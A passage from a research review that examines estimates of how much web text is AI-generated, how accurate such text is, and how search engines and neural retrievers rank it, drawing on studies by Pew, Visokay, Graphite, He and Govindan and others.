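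Weighting is also an unlikely cause. Visokay and colleagues corrected for their oversampling of central domains, and the Pew team drew pages at random, which should give the same mix of domains. Even on the most central domains, where AI text is rarest, the estimate across all languages is 11.6%, so no reweighting of the centrality groups could bring the average down to 10%.

The two teams may have defined English pages differently. The 32.8% estimate covers pages on which Common Crawl detected only English. Pages that combine English with another language have a lower AI share of 20.2%. If the Pew sample also included all of these mixed-language pages, the comparable estimate would be 27.6%.

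Minimum length probably matters most. Visokay and colleagues set a 500-character minimum, which excluded 42% of captures, whereas Pew mentions no minimum in its methodology. A login page or picture gallery has too little prose to be recognisable as AI text, but it still counts as a page. If 42% of the Pew sample were such pages and the detector flagged none of them, a flagged share of 27–34% would fall to 16–20%.

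Visokay and colleagues give a similar figure. They write that open Pangram would flag roughly 13 to 19% of all English captures if they skipped text extraction, and that this range "brackets" Pew's 10%. But 10% lies below the range, and they don't show how they calculated the range. Even by their estimate, at least three percentage points of the gap remain unexplained.

The teams also gave the detector different text. Visokay and colleagues used Trafilatura, a program that tries to keep only the main text of a page. Bestvater and colleagues used Common Crawl's plain-text files, which strip out the code but can keep menus, footers and lists of links. An AI-written article surrounded by a long menu might therefore get a lower score and fall below the cut-off of 0.2. Pew's check with the commercial detector Pangram 3.3 wouldn't necessarily reveal this, because any extra text would affect both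 detectors.

There is some indirect evidence for such an effect. Open Pangram flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT in the Pew survey and 4.5% of older English-language pages in the survey by Visokay and colleagues, so the Pew procedure produced fewer flags even when there was almost no AI text to find. The estimate from Visokay and colleagues is also about three times the Pew figure for both .com and .org pages, which looks more like a general difference in procedure than a disagreement about one kind of site. But short pages or different cut-offs could produce the same pattern. The Pew team chose a cut-off of 0.2 to match Pangram 3.3, whereas Visokay and colleagues set theirs to flag 1% of human text in a test set.

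The Pew result can also be adjusted in the other direction. If all the flagged pages were among the 58% with enough text, they make up 10% of all pages but about 17% of the pages with enough text. Correcting for false positives and for a sensitivity between 72.5% and 93% then gives an AI share of 17 to 22%. The two surveys therefore support a range of about 17 to 33% for English pages with a reasonable amount of prose. This range is much wider than the 32.2 to 33.4% that Visokay and colleagues report, because their interval leaves out differences in how researchers choose and prepare pages.

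The age of web pages gives some reason to doubt the top of this range. If about half of new articles are AI text, and the share is no higher among other new pages, then a third of all pages can be AI text only if at least two-thirds of all pages date from after ChatGPT's release. The Pew figures suggested that about a quarter do. Both calculations are crude, and a business may use AI to rewrite an old page without changing its address. A more direct test would be to run both procedures on the same few thousand pages, changing one step at a time.

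### Where AI text is concentrated

The surveys agree much better on where AI text is common than on how much there is. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 29.5% of .com pages contain AI text, compared with 20.4% of .net pages, 14.6% of .org, 6.1% of .edu and 5.8% of .gov. In the Pew survey, the .com share for the first half of 2026 was also about twice the .org share, and the .edu and .gov shares were both around 1%.

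University and government sites differ from shops in page length, language and other ways that could affect these figures. When Visokay and colleagues gave every domain type the same mix of language, length and centrality, most of the difference remained: .com fell to 26.4%, .gov rose to 7.5% and .edu rose to 7.0%. Few .gov and .edu pages resemble typical .com pages, so their adjusted figures rely more on the model's extrapolation and are less certain than the others.

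AI text is also more common on sites that few others link to. In the most central group of domains, which includes WordPress.org, the European Union, Harvard and the *Financial Times*, 11.6% of pages contain AI text. The share is 27.5% in the least central group, which consists mainly of small businesses, local organisations and personal sites. The two least central groups, which include a Swedish rabbit breeder, a dog-walking service in Louisville and a French roofing contractor, hold 70.5% of pages and account for 78.8% of the increase in AI text since the end of 2021.

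The egg network and a roofing contractor that uses AI to describe its services both have a commercial reason to publish, though they are otherwise very different. He and Govindan found a clear financial incentive behind 79.6% of AI-dominant sites in their Common Crawl sample and 59.9% of other sites. Many of the AI-dominant sites belonged to plumbers, clinics and software companies. Personal and organisational sites were rarely AI-dominant. The AI-dominant sites were also less likely to offer subscriptions or ask for donations, which suggests their owners earn more from single visits than from returning readers.

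AI text is less common in languages other than English, although the evidence is weaker. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 17.0% of pages with no English contain AI text. This figure ranges from 13.3% to 18.4% depending on the assumptions in their model, while the English estimate barely changes. Open Pangram was the only detector used on these pages, and it detected just over a third of the non-English AI text in tests. The category also combines languages as different as French and Japanese, so 17.0% is not an estimate for any one of them.

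### Is the growth speeding up?

Visokay and colleagues estimate that the AI share of all pages grew by 4.6 percentage points a year from February 2023 to January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year from then until August 2026. Growth sped up in every language group, but by much less on pages without English.

| Pages | AI share, August 2026 | Growth per year, February 2023 to January 2025 | Growth per year, January 2025 to August 2026 |
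|---|---|---|---|
| All languages | 24% | 4.6 points | 8.1 points |
| English only | 32.8% | 6.7 points | 10.8 points |
| English and another language | 20.2% | 2.7 points | 9.2 points |
| No English | 17.0% | 3.7 points | 4.8 points |

The Pew survey shows a similar trend at a lower level. Bestvater and colleagues flagged 4.7% of .com pages in the second half of 2024 and about twice that share, 9.35%, in the first half of 2026. The estimate from Visokay and colleagues for all pages also roughly doubled between January 2025 and August 2026. This agreement gives the trend some support, but an increase in open Pangram's false positives would raise both estimates.

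Graphite's results seem to conflict with this, since the AI share of new English articles has stayed near 50% since early 2025. A steady share of new articles can still raise the AI share of all pages as new pages join or replace old ones. But if the web keeps adding pages at the same rate, the overall share should approach 50% more and more slowly, so faster growth needs another explanation.

AI text may still be spreading on pages that Graphite leaves out, such as product descriptions and business home pages. Publishing may also have sped up. For older sites from Bing's results that later became AI-dominant, He and Govindan found that the Internet Archive captured new pages from the typical site 2.3 times as fast after ChatGPT's release as before. For other sites, the rate fell to 0.7 times its earlier level. Both trends could be true under either explanation. A third possibility is that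 changes in detector accuracy distort one or both trends.

Visokay and colleagues fitted different versions of their model to the full data. Their estimates of the AI share in August 2026 ranged only from 22.3 to 24.2% across all versions that let detector accuracy shift once after 2021 and let the AI share change over time. The estimate rose to 27.7% when accuracy had to stay the same, but that version fitted the data much worse. The pilot on a smaller sample, which let the false-positive rate keep drifting, gave a much wider range of 9 to 22%. All these estimates are far below the 90% of online content that Europol, the EU police agency, expected AI to generate by 2026, according to Axios's account of a 2022 Europol report.

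### Newspapers, Wikipedia and machine translation

AI text is less common in newspapers than in online articles generally. Russell and colleagues, in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, examined 186,000 articles that 1,500 newspapers published in the summer of 2025. According to Visokay and colleagues, the study detected AI use in roughly 9% of the articles, mostly in small local outlets. Graphite's figure for new English articles at that time was about 50%. The newspaper figure covers only new articles, so the share of a newspaper's whole archive would be much lower.

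The best-known estimate for Wikipedia is from 2024 and may well be out of date. In *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff used the detectors GPTZero and Binoculars to check newly created articles. They set the detectors to flag 1% of articles from before GPT-3.5, and the detectors then flagged over 5% of new English ones. They treat this result as a lower bound. It is weak evidence about Wikipedia as a whole, since most articles are older, and it doesn't count AI text that editors add to existing articles.

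Machines produced a lot of web text before ChatGPT, especially translations. *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* (2024), by Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues, examined sentences that appear on the web in many languages. The translations were often poor, which suggested that machines had made them. A paper by He and Govindan cites this study as evidence that much of the web in languages with fewer online resources is machine-translated. Much of that text came from older translation systems, and surveys of AI text aren't designed to count it. A low estimate of AI text in such a language therefore doesn't mean that people wrote most of the pages.

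## Is AI text less accurate than the text it joins?

The accuracy of AI text depends on who publishes it and how carefully they check it. AI-written newspaper articles contain made-up claims far more often than other articles, while health information that researchers requested from chatbots has compared well with ordinary sources. A test on new websites found no rise in factual errors as AI text spread, but it was too small to settle the question.

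### Errors on new websites

Dolezal and colleagues, who found AI text on 35% of new sites by mid-2025, also tested whether errors became more common as that share grew. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, extracted up to five checkable claims from each page, such as dates and statistics, and skipped opinions, predictions and vague statements. The team paid 50 people to each check the claims from five articles. The checkers searched for evidence on each claim and chose one of four verdicts: supported, refuted, conflicting evidence or not enough evidence. Each month's error rate was the share of claims the checkers refuted.

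Over 33 months, the error rate did not rise with the AI share. The correlation was slightly negative (ρ = −0.19, p = 0.27), and one at least this strong would appear about a quarter of the time if the two were unrelated.

Fifty people checking five articles each can cover at most 250 articles, or seven to eight per month. Some articles went to two checkers, so the real number was lower. Suppose 10% of claims on human pages are false, and 20% of those on AI pages. As the AI share rises from zero to 35%, the overall error rate rises only from 10% to 13.5%. But with at most 38 claims a month, chance typically moves the monthly rate about five points either way. A test of this size would miss that rise about four times in five. The negative correlation is weak evidence against a large rise in errors, but it can't show that AI pages are as accurate as human ones.

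The AI share grew fairly steadily, so the test mostly compares later months with earlier ones, and other changes over those years could hide an effect. Comparing AI pages directly with human pages would avoid this problem, but the team published such comparisons only for tone and similarity, not for accuracy. They also don't report the overall share of refuted claims or how often two checkers agreed. The checkers took 41 minutes on average for up to 25 claims, which may be too little time to refute a false claim about an obscure subject.

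Claims that nobody can verify don't count as errors in this test. In an interview quoted in The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform*, Dolezal said that AI might be "quietly increasing the volume of unverifiable claims". An agent that repeats such a claim may spread an error that no fact-checker can refute.

### Six beliefs about AI text

Dolezal and colleagues tested six popular beliefs about AI text, including one about its accuracy. They also surveyed 853 US adults, about 300 of whom responded to each statement.

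| Belief about the web as AI text spreads | What the team measured | Correlation with AI share | p-value | Respondents who agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The range of ideas shrinks | Similarity in meaning between pages | 0.47 | 0.004 | 60.9% |
| Factual errors become more common | Share of claims refuted | −0.19 | 0.27 | 75.1% |
| Writing becomes artificially cheerful | Share of pages with a positive tone | 0.56 | 0.0003 | 72.0% |
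| Articles link to fewer sources | Links per 1,000 words | −0.12 | 0.48 | 69.9% |
| Text gets longer but has less content | How far a program can compress the text | −0.02 | 0.89 | 60.7% |
| Individual writing styles disappear | Overlap in three-character sequences | 0.24 | 0.17 | 83.0% |

Only the results on similarity and tone were statistically significant, and both remain significant after a standard correction for running six tests. AI pages averaged 0.70 for positive tone, compared with 0.34 for other pages. There was no significant evidence for the most common belief, that individual styles are disappearing. The 75.1% figure for errors may be wrong, because the paper's percentages for agreement, neutrality and disagreement on that statement add up to 110%.

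The survey and the accuracy test also measured different things. Respondents judged whether they were encountering more errors, which depends on what search engines and social media show them, while the test sampled new sites whether or not anyone visited them. Attitudes to AI may also have influenced the survey answers. Among respondents who took a side, 88.3% of those who rarely used AI believed in the harms, compared with 76.2% of regular users.

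### News and encyclopedias

The clearest direct comparison comes from newspapers. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* reports a manual review of 100 articles that the detector Pangram labelled AI-generated and 100 that it labelled human-written. The reviewers found at least one hallucinated claim, such as a fabricated quote, a wrong statistic or a misdated event, in 41 of the AI articles and 5 of the human ones.

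A gap this large is very unlikely to be due to chance, but AI may not be its only cause. Pangram flagged AI use in 9.3% of articles from newspapers with a circulation below 100,000 and 1.7% of articles from larger newspapers. Small newspapers may also have fewer editors to catch mistakes, whether a person or AI made them. Apart from checking quotations, the paper includes no large-scale test of accuracy.

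Even a large gap in accuracy between AI and other text has a limited effect on overall accuracy while the share of AI text is low. Pangram labelled 5.2% of the newspaper articles as AI-generated. If 41% of these and 5% of all others contain a hallucinated claim, the overall share is about 7%, compared with 5% if there were no AI articles.

On Wikipedia, the main problem has been citations that don't support the text. Wiki Education, a non-profit that trains new Wikipedia editors, ran 3,078 articles from its programmes through Pangram, an AI-text detector, which flagged 178. Staff then checked the flagged articles. According to Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, only 7% cited sources that didn't exist, but more than two-thirds cited real, relevant sources that didn't contain the information attributed to them. In most of the flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence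 failed verification.

Such a sentence may still be true, but an answer based on it isn't reliable in the sense used here, because the original source doesn't support it. Staff didn't check a matching group of human-written articles, so nobody knows how much of the problem is due to AI and how much to inexperienced editors. An update, Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026), reports that text flagged by Pangram is still likely to fail verification. Pangram has an interest in such findings. Its staff co-wrote the newspaper study, and it gave Wiki Education free access to its detector.

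Grokipedia, an AI-written encyclopedia that Elon Musk launched in October 2025, has similar problems. Its article on the singer Feist stated that her father died in May 2021 and cited a 2017 ranking of Canadian indie songs. PolitiFact pointed out that the ranking doesn't mention his death and was published while he was still alive.

AI-written encyclopedias also differ in accuracy. *LLMpedia* (2026) compares Grokipedia with an encyclopedia the researchers generated from a language model's own knowledge. Grokipedia's wording was closer to Wikipedia's, but its rate of false claims was more than twice that of the generated encyclopedia. The researchers were judging their own system, but the result suggests that text can resemble a good source without being as accurate.

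### When AI text does well

Health studies are more favourable to AI text. In *Assessing Quality, Readability, and Transparency of Online and AI-Generated Information*, human raters found no significant difference in quality between websites and AI text about type 2 diabetes, though both were only "fair". *A comparative study of AI chatbots and traditional medical sources* found that ChatGPT and Gemini were more scientifically accurate than a traditional source on hysterectomy and followed guidelines more closely, but their text was harder to read.

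These studies measure what chatbots write when researchers ask them medical questions. A site owner who wants hundreds of cheap articles may use a weaker model, give it poor instructions and publish the output unread. The studies therefore show that AI health pages can be good, but they don't give an error rate for those already on the web.

AI text also did well in a study of peer reviews, where the model could work from the paper under review. *Sem-Detect* (2026) compared reviews of 30 papers submitted to a machine learning conference. Human reviews averaged 0.32 false claims each, and AI reviews averaged between 0.03 and 0.17, depending on the model. However, a language model did the fact-checking and may have missed errors that it would have made itself.

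Models can still add unsupported details when they have a source. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) also used a language model to check 41,331 summaries of news articles. In the average summary, 2.5% of sentences contradicted the article and 14.7% contained something the article couldn't confirm. Checkers who count only contradictions would miss most of these problems, which fits Dolezal's concern about unverifiable claims.

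### Editing and translation

Some AI text is human writing that a model has edited, and editing can improve a page. Dolezal and colleagues suggest that AI could help people join online discussions if they write in a second language or have trouble with writing. For example, a nurse who knows a treatment well but writes poor English could use a model to explain it clearly, then check whether the model had changed her facts. The newspaper review can't show how accurate such pages are, because it left out articles that mixed human and AI writing.

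Models can make text easier to read. In *Readability analysis of breast cancer resources shared on X*, ChatGPT rewrote five articles for patients and lowered their average reading level from US school grade 12.6 to 6.6, within the grade 6 to 8 range recommended by the American Medical Association. But readability scores don't measure whether the rewriting preserved the medical facts.

Checking is harder when the person using AI doesn't know the subject or the language. *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* (2026) cites research by Zhou and colleagues, who found that language models made complex Wikipedia tasks easier but left editors to verify the results. Newcomers often had to do this before they had learned how. In 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding ‘Hallucinations’ to Wikipedia Articles*, editors describe translations with swapped sources, new sentences that had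 no source, and paragraphs based on unrelated material. English Wikipedia banned chatbot-written text in March 2026 but still allows AI-assisted translation and minor copyediting.

### AI-generated news sites

Many AI-generated news sites publish with little or no human checking. By March 2026, NewsGuard (2026), a company that rates news sites, had identified 3,006 "AI content farms". The number had more than doubled in a year and was growing by 300 to 500 a month. One site claimed that Coca-Cola had threatened to drop its Super Bowl sponsorship over the choice of half-time performer, but Coca-Cola doesn't sponsor the Super Bowl. NewsGuard linked 358 of the sites to a pro-Russian influence operation.

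NewsGuard counts sites that meet four criteria, which Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues list in *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation*: AI produces a substantial portion of the content, there is strong evidence of little human oversight, readers could assume that people wrote the content, and the site doesn't clearly disclose its use of AI. A site can meet all four without publishing anything false, and the error rate of the counted sites is unknown.

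Jean-Marc Manach, a journalist at the French news site Next, had found more than 4,000 AI-generated news sites by July 2025 (Waugh, *Journalist says 4,000 fake AI news websites created to game Google algorithms*, 2025). A year later, the figure was nearly 15,000, according to GESTE's *Les sites d’information générés par l’IA poursuivent leur progression* (2026). That is about five times as many as NewsGuard found in 16 languages, even though most of the sites in the French count are in one language, French. Such counts depend heavily on the criteria and on how hard people search, so some of the growth may come from better detection.

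The number of sites also overstates the number of independent publishers. *He’s found 15 000+ fake AI news sites* (Jordaan, 2026) reports that fewer than 300 operators run most of them. Many of the articles translate or paraphrase real journalism. One operator's decision can affect several sites at once. For example, Brown Brothers Media, which bought struggling news sites and filled them with AI text, stopped publishing after a Futurism investigation (Dupré and Christian, 2026, *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites*).

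### Why shared errors matter

Copying weakens corroboration even if the copies are as accurate as the original. In the earlier example, an agent takes the majority answer from three pages that are each wrong 10% of the time. The majority is wrong 2.8% of the time if the pages err independently, but 10% of the time if they all repeat one source.

Real pages may fall between these cases. The middle column below assumes that for half of the questions all the pages repeat one source, and for the other half they are independent.

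| Pages read | Majority wrong if pages are independent | If they share one source half the time | If they always share one source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 6.4% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 5.4% | 10% |
| Very many | Almost 0% | 5% | 10% |

Reading more pages can't bring the error rate in the middle column below 5%, because it doesn't help with questions where every page has the same source. Higher accuracy may not make up for sharing a source. Three AI pages that repeat one source with a 5% error rate give a wrong majority answer more often than three independent pages that are each wrong 10% of the time.

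Agreement between pages can also make an agent too confident if the pages aren't independent. In this example, three independent pages that agree are right 99.9% of the time, while three copies of one page, which always agree, are right only 90% of the time. Grokipedia and Wikipedia are often not independent. *What did Elon change?* (2025) found that 56% of the Grokipedia articles it examined derived from Wikipedia, and these were on average 90% similar to the originals.

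Dolezal and colleagues found that AI pages were 33% more similar in meaning to each other than other pages were, though both scores were low (0.070 and 0.053, where 1 means identical). This is only indirect evidence of shared errors. The team compared random pages, so AI pages could score higher because they cover a narrower range of subjects. A better test of corroboration would compare pages that answer the same question.

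### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Pages can share errors without copying each other if their authors used models that make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choice among the wrong answers. In a second dataset of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. As models improve, they may therefore make fewer mistakes but share more of those that remain.

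Random choice is a weak baseline, though, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and people who don't know the answer would also tend to pick them. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, and compares this with the correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 that earlier research typically found between human forecasters. However, the people and the models answered different questions, and a surprising event can make every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

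AI models don't all miss the same errors. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and asked several AI systems to find them. The best system found 71, and together they found 93. Litvak tested how well the systems find errors, which may differ from how they make them. Still, the result suggests that a page written with a different model can add some evidence, though probably less than an independent human source would.

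## Do search engines keep low-quality AI pages out of their results?

Search engines remove a lot of crude spam, but there is little evidence that they exclude text for being AI-generated. In two studies from 2025, roughly a tenth of the results on Bing and of the articles on Google were AI text. Both studies measured how common AI text was, not whether it was accurate.

### Product-review spam in 2022 and 2023

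The most thorough outside study of search spam mostly predates the growth of AI text. Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024), in *Is Google Getting Worse?*, followed 7,392 searches such as "best headphones" and "best anvils" for about a year, until September 2023. Roughly every two weeks they collected the top 20 results from Bing, DuckDuckGo and Startpage, which passes on Google's results. For comparison, they ran the same searches on ChatNoir, a research engine that searched a fixed collection of 200 million popular pages and ranked them by simple word matching.

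The team looked for affiliate links, which earn a site a commission when a reader buys something through them. Only 2.35% of pages in the fixed collection had them, compared with 18% of ChatNoir's results, 29% of Startpage's and just over 40% of Bing's and DuckDuckGo's. ChatNoir's share was lower than the other search engines' partly because it found fewer reviews of any kind. But the team also classified the most common sites by hand, and counted 9% of them as spam on Startpage, 23% on Bing and 31% on DuckDuckGo.

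Higher-ranked pages had more affiliate links on average. The correlation between position and affiliate links was −0.99 when calculated from the averages at each of 20 positions, but the links were a poor guide to where any single page would rank.

Over the year, spam sites usually disappeared quickly, often after a Google update, and affiliate pages then slowly became more common again until the next update. Google's results ended the year with somewhat less affiliate spam than at the start. Bing's most link-heavy pages had almost 70% fewer affiliate links in August 2023 than in February. The pages' vocabulary became more repetitive on all three engines. Bevendorff and colleagues concluded that search engines and spammers were in a constant struggle, a weaker claim than 404 Media's headline, *Google Search Really Has Gotten Worse, Researchers Find*.

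The researchers suspected that some of the repetitive pages were AI text but didn't test this. They also noticed two business models that don't depend on AI. Some spam sites used web addresses that their original owners had probably sold or lost to hijackers, and some magazines had added a separate section of low-quality reviews to a respectable site. Google announced rules against both six months after data collection ended.

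### What Google forbids

Google's *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024) introduced three spam policies. The one on scaled content abuse forbids producing many pages mainly to manipulate search rankings rather than help users. Google applies it regardless of how the pages were made. Its examples include using AI to generate many pages without adding value, automatically translating scraped pages, and spreading pages across several sites to hide how many there are.

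Expired domain abuse means buying a lapsed web address and reusing it mainly to rank well. One of Google's examples is casino pages at a former elementary school's address. The trick can work because other sites still link to the old address.

The site reputation policy prohibits outside content that a well-known site hosts mainly because the site already ranks well. Google's *New ways we're tackling spammy, low-quality content on Search* gives the example of payday loan reviews on a trusted educational website. The policy allows ordinary guest columns, syndicated news and forum posts.

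None of these policies forbids AI-written text. Google advises site owners that generative AI can help with researching a topic and adding structure to original content, and warns against using it to produce many pages that add no value. A plumber whose website uses accurate AI-written text to describe each service is probably within the rules. The huge network of sites about eggs and similar subjects, each of which credits all its articles to a single invented author, probably breaks them.

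Purpose and added value are hard to judge from a page, and neither is the same as accuracy. For example, a person who writes one careful but mistaken article breaks none of the three policies.

Google enforces its policies with automated systems and human reviewers, and offending sites can rank lower or disappear from the results. Enforcement of its site reputation policy is now weaker in Europe. In November 2025, the European Commission opened a case over whether the policy punished publishers for legitimate ways of making money. Google risked a fine of up to 10% of its global turnover under the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law for the largest platforms. Stanciuc (2026), in *Google stops demoting EU publishers under its spam policy from Sunday*, reports that human reviewers' demotions under this policy stopped applying to users in the EU, Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein on August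 30, 2026, so the same page may rank differently there than elsewhere. Google can still treat the hosted pages there as separate from the main site and rank them on their own merits.

### Google's updates in 2025 and 2026

Google also changes its ranking through spam updates, which change how it detects spam, and core updates, which change ranking more broadly. The dates below come from Google's status dashboard, except the last, which comes from *Google November 2026 Broad Core Update Is Done Rolling Out* (Schwartz, 2026).

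| Start | Type | Time to roll out |
|---|---|---|
| March 13, 2025 | Core | 14 days |
| June 30, 2025 | Core | 17 days |
| August 26, 2025 | Spam | 27 days |
| December 11, 2025 | Core | 18 days |
| March 24, 2026 | Spam | Under 1 day |
| March 27, 2026 | Core | 12 days |
| May 21, 2026 | Core | 12 days |
| June 24, 2026 | Spam | 2 days |
| August 18, 2026 | Spam | 3 days |
| November 10, 2026 | Core | 14 days |

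Google released three spam updates in 2024, one in 2025 and three in 2026 by August, so the recent increase is little evidence of a new crackdown. The time an update takes to roll out also doesn't show how many results it changes.

Google published very little about what these updates did. Google's *August 2026 spam update* (2026) is a short dashboard entry, and PPC Land's *Google's third spam update of 2026 hits every language and region* (2026) notes that Google released the update without a list of targets, a blog post or a new policy. Google described the November core update as "a regular update designed to better surface relevant, satisfying content". When it demoted content farms in 2011, Google did give the share of queries affected.

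### How-to searches on Bing

Outside researchers He and Govindan measured more directly how often AI-dominant sites appear in Bing's results. Between February and August 2025, they searched Bing for the titles of 10,000 random articles from wikiHow, a site of how-to guides. At least one AI-dominant site appeared in the top ten results for 43.8% of the searches, and in the top 20 for 63.5%.

These percentages sound high partly because a search counts if it returns even one AI-dominant site. The 2,470 AI-dominant sites appeared about 6.1 times each, so they made up roughly 15,000 of 200,000 results, or 7.5%. This figure assumes that none of the sites He and Govindan couldn't classify were AI-dominant. They left more than two-thirds of all sites unclassified, mostly because those sites had fewer than 15 usable pages. If AI-dominant sites were as common among the unclassified sites as among the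 classified ones, the share would be about 14%.

In Bing's top 20 results, AI-dominant sites ranked almost level with others. Their median position was 12.0, compared with 11.0 for other sites, and their average position was 11.7, compared with 11.2. So Bing barely demoted them. It might still have kept many other AI-dominant sites out of the top 20, but this comparison includes only sites that got in.

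Comparing Bing's results with the web at large provides a rough check. He and Govindan's 13.6% for Bing lies between their 7.3% for all crawled sites and 20.9% for the newest ones. In a smaller pilot, *Did I Just Browse A Website Written by LLMs?*, He, Govindan and Madhyastha (2025) found that 10% of the sites in Bing's results were AI-dominant, compared with 4.3% of all crawled sites and 10.1% of those first crawled in 2024 or 2025. Both results are about what one would expect from an engine that ignores AI authorship and shows a mixture of old and new sites.

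### Old addresses and cheap advertising

Two-thirds of the AI-dominant sites in Bing's results used web addresses that existed before 2023. About a third of these had been almost unused or dormant before someone filled them with AI text. Only about 6% of other sites with similarly old addresses had such a history. HackySackGame.com, for example, showed a placeholder page in 2013 and later published advice on injuries. CGS.org once belonged to the non-profit Center for Governmental Studies and now hosts blog posts on subjects from the weather to tattoos.

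Most of the other old sites seem to have switched from human writing to AI text. He and Govindan examined 883 of them that had enough pages from both before and after ChatGPT's release. Their detector flagged 5.4% of the earlier pages and 65.3% of the later ones. On one site, every car-maintenance guide from after the switch began with stray formatting code, almost certainly left over from a model's output.

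An established address may bring existing links and some trust. AI text can appear at such addresses too, so a site's age is a poor signal for an agent trying to avoid it.

Across both samples, 16.9% of AI-dominant sites carried ads from Google's AdSense, compared with 12.1% of other sites. Google therefore sells ads on some of the kinds of pages its search engine tries to demote. More selective ad networks, such as Mediavine and Raptive, appeared on 3.7% of AI-dominant sites and 6.3% of others.

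Advertising accounts also help identify owners, because the ad revenue from sites that share an AdSense account goes to the same person or company. Among sites with an identifiable account, 17.3% of the AI-dominant ones shared theirs with another site, about twice the rate for other sites. Some owners run both AI-dominant sites and other sites.

A site can be worth running even if nobody reads it. He and Govindan found 32 near-identical sites that carried no ads or affiliate links. All of them linked to customers of SAPE, a Russian network where sites buy links to rank higher in search results. Their articles on jewellery and science are presumably there to make the links look natural to search engines.

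The low cost of AI text makes demotion a weaker deterrent than it was against Demand Media. If a site earns $5 in advertising per thousand visits, an article that costs two cents to generate pays for itself after four visits, while a $15 freelance article needs 3,000. Hosting and other costs raise both figures, but if a search engine cut traffic to both articles by 90%, the freelance article could easily lose money while the AI article stayed profitable.

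### Articles on Google

Graphite's *How Does AI-Generated Content Perform in Search and Answer Engines?* reaches a more reassuring conclusion about Google. In June 2025, Graphite collected the first two pages of results for 31,493 keywords and kept only English articles and lists. The detector Surfer classified 86% of these as human-written and 14% as mostly AI text. Among the articles ranked first, only 7% were classified as AI. When a keyword returned both kinds, Graphite picked one of each at random and found that the human article tended to rank higher. The difference was statistically significant, but Graphite doesn't report how many places it was.

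Graphite sells search marketing to clients including Adobe and Upwork. It offers an alternative to cheap AI articles, so it has a commercial interest in finding that they don't rank well. Graphite also suggests that AI drafts with heavy human editing may do better, but it didn't test them.

In Graphite's own tests, Surfer wrongly flagged 4.2% of human articles as AI-generated and missed 0.6% of AI articles. Correcting for these errors lowers the estimated AI share from 14% to about 10%, and from 7% to about 3% for first-place results. However, the AI articles in that test came from GPT-4o, according to Axios. If Surfer missed more text from other models, the true shares would be higher.

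The larger problem is that Graphite compares the 14% with the AI share of new articles, while Google also shows old ones. Graphite estimates that about half of new articles are AI text, and takes the difference as a sign that AI articles perform poorly. But if 28% of the articles in Google's results were recent, and half of those were AI text, the AI share would be 14% even if Google didn't demote AI articles. Age could also explain why AI articles are rarer at the top, since older pages have had more time to collect links. Graphite acknowledges that many hidden factors affect ranking, but doesn't report the age of the articles.

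| | He and Govindan | Graphite |
|---|---|---|
| Engine | Bing | Google |
| Date | February to August 2025 | June 2025 |
| Searches | 10,000 how-to titles | 31,493 keywords in ten subject areas |
| Unit | Site with at least 15 usable pages | English article or list |
| What counts as AI | Most of the site's prose | More than half of the article |
| AI share | 13.6% of classified sites | 14% of articles |
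| Effect on ranking | Median position 12.0, compared with 11.0 | 7% of articles in first place |

The two studies' findings on the amount of AI text are closer than their summaries suggest. If five of Google's top ten results were articles, and each had an independent 10% chance of being AI text, 41% of searches would show at least one AI article in the top ten, close to the 43.8% for AI-dominant sites on Bing.

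The studies disagree about ranking. Google may be better at demoting poor pages, which would fit the higher spam levels Bevendorff and colleagues found on Bing. The type of search could also matter, because a how-to title matches the generic guides that AI-dominant sites publish in large numbers. A site's average position also hides differences between its pages, while Graphite compared articles that appeared for the same keyword. Separating these explanations would require running the same searches and the same detector on both engines.

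Graphite suspects that the AI share of new articles stopped growing because publishers noticed that AI-generated articles rank poorly. That is possible, but Graphite didn't measure traffic or profit. These articles are so cheap to produce that publishers may keep making them even if they rank poorly.

### Do ranking models prefer AI text?

Some experiments suggest that one part of the ranking process, the neural retriever, could favour AI text. This model turns a query and each page into lists of numbers and scores the page by how well the two lists match. To test for a preference, researchers have a language model rewrite a human passage while keeping its meaning, then check which version the retriever ranks higher. In 2024, Dai and colleagues found that common retrievers ranked the AI version higher, an effect known as source bias. *Perplexity Trap* (2025) proposed that retrievers overrate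 predictable (low-perplexity) text.

Later work has narrowed the claim. Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, tested 13 retrievers on 14 datasets. They gave each of the top five places a weight, *w*ᵢ = 1/log₂(1 + *i*), so that first place counts 1 and fifth place about 0.39. The preference score is

(weight of places held by human text − weight of places held by AI text) / total weight.

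The score ranges from −1, if AI text fills all five places, to 1, if human text does. It is about −0.28 if AI text is in first, third and fifth place and human text is in second and fourth.

Five of the retrievers were trained mainly on queries paired with relevant passages. They favoured AI text in all 70 combinations of retriever and dataset, significantly in 61. The others showed no consistent preference, and one general-purpose model, BCE, favoured human text on 12 of the 14 datasets. When the team trained three retrievers that lacked this training on MS MARCO, a large set of such pairs, all three shifted toward AI text, with Contriever's score on MS MARCO itself falling from 0.280 to 0.012.

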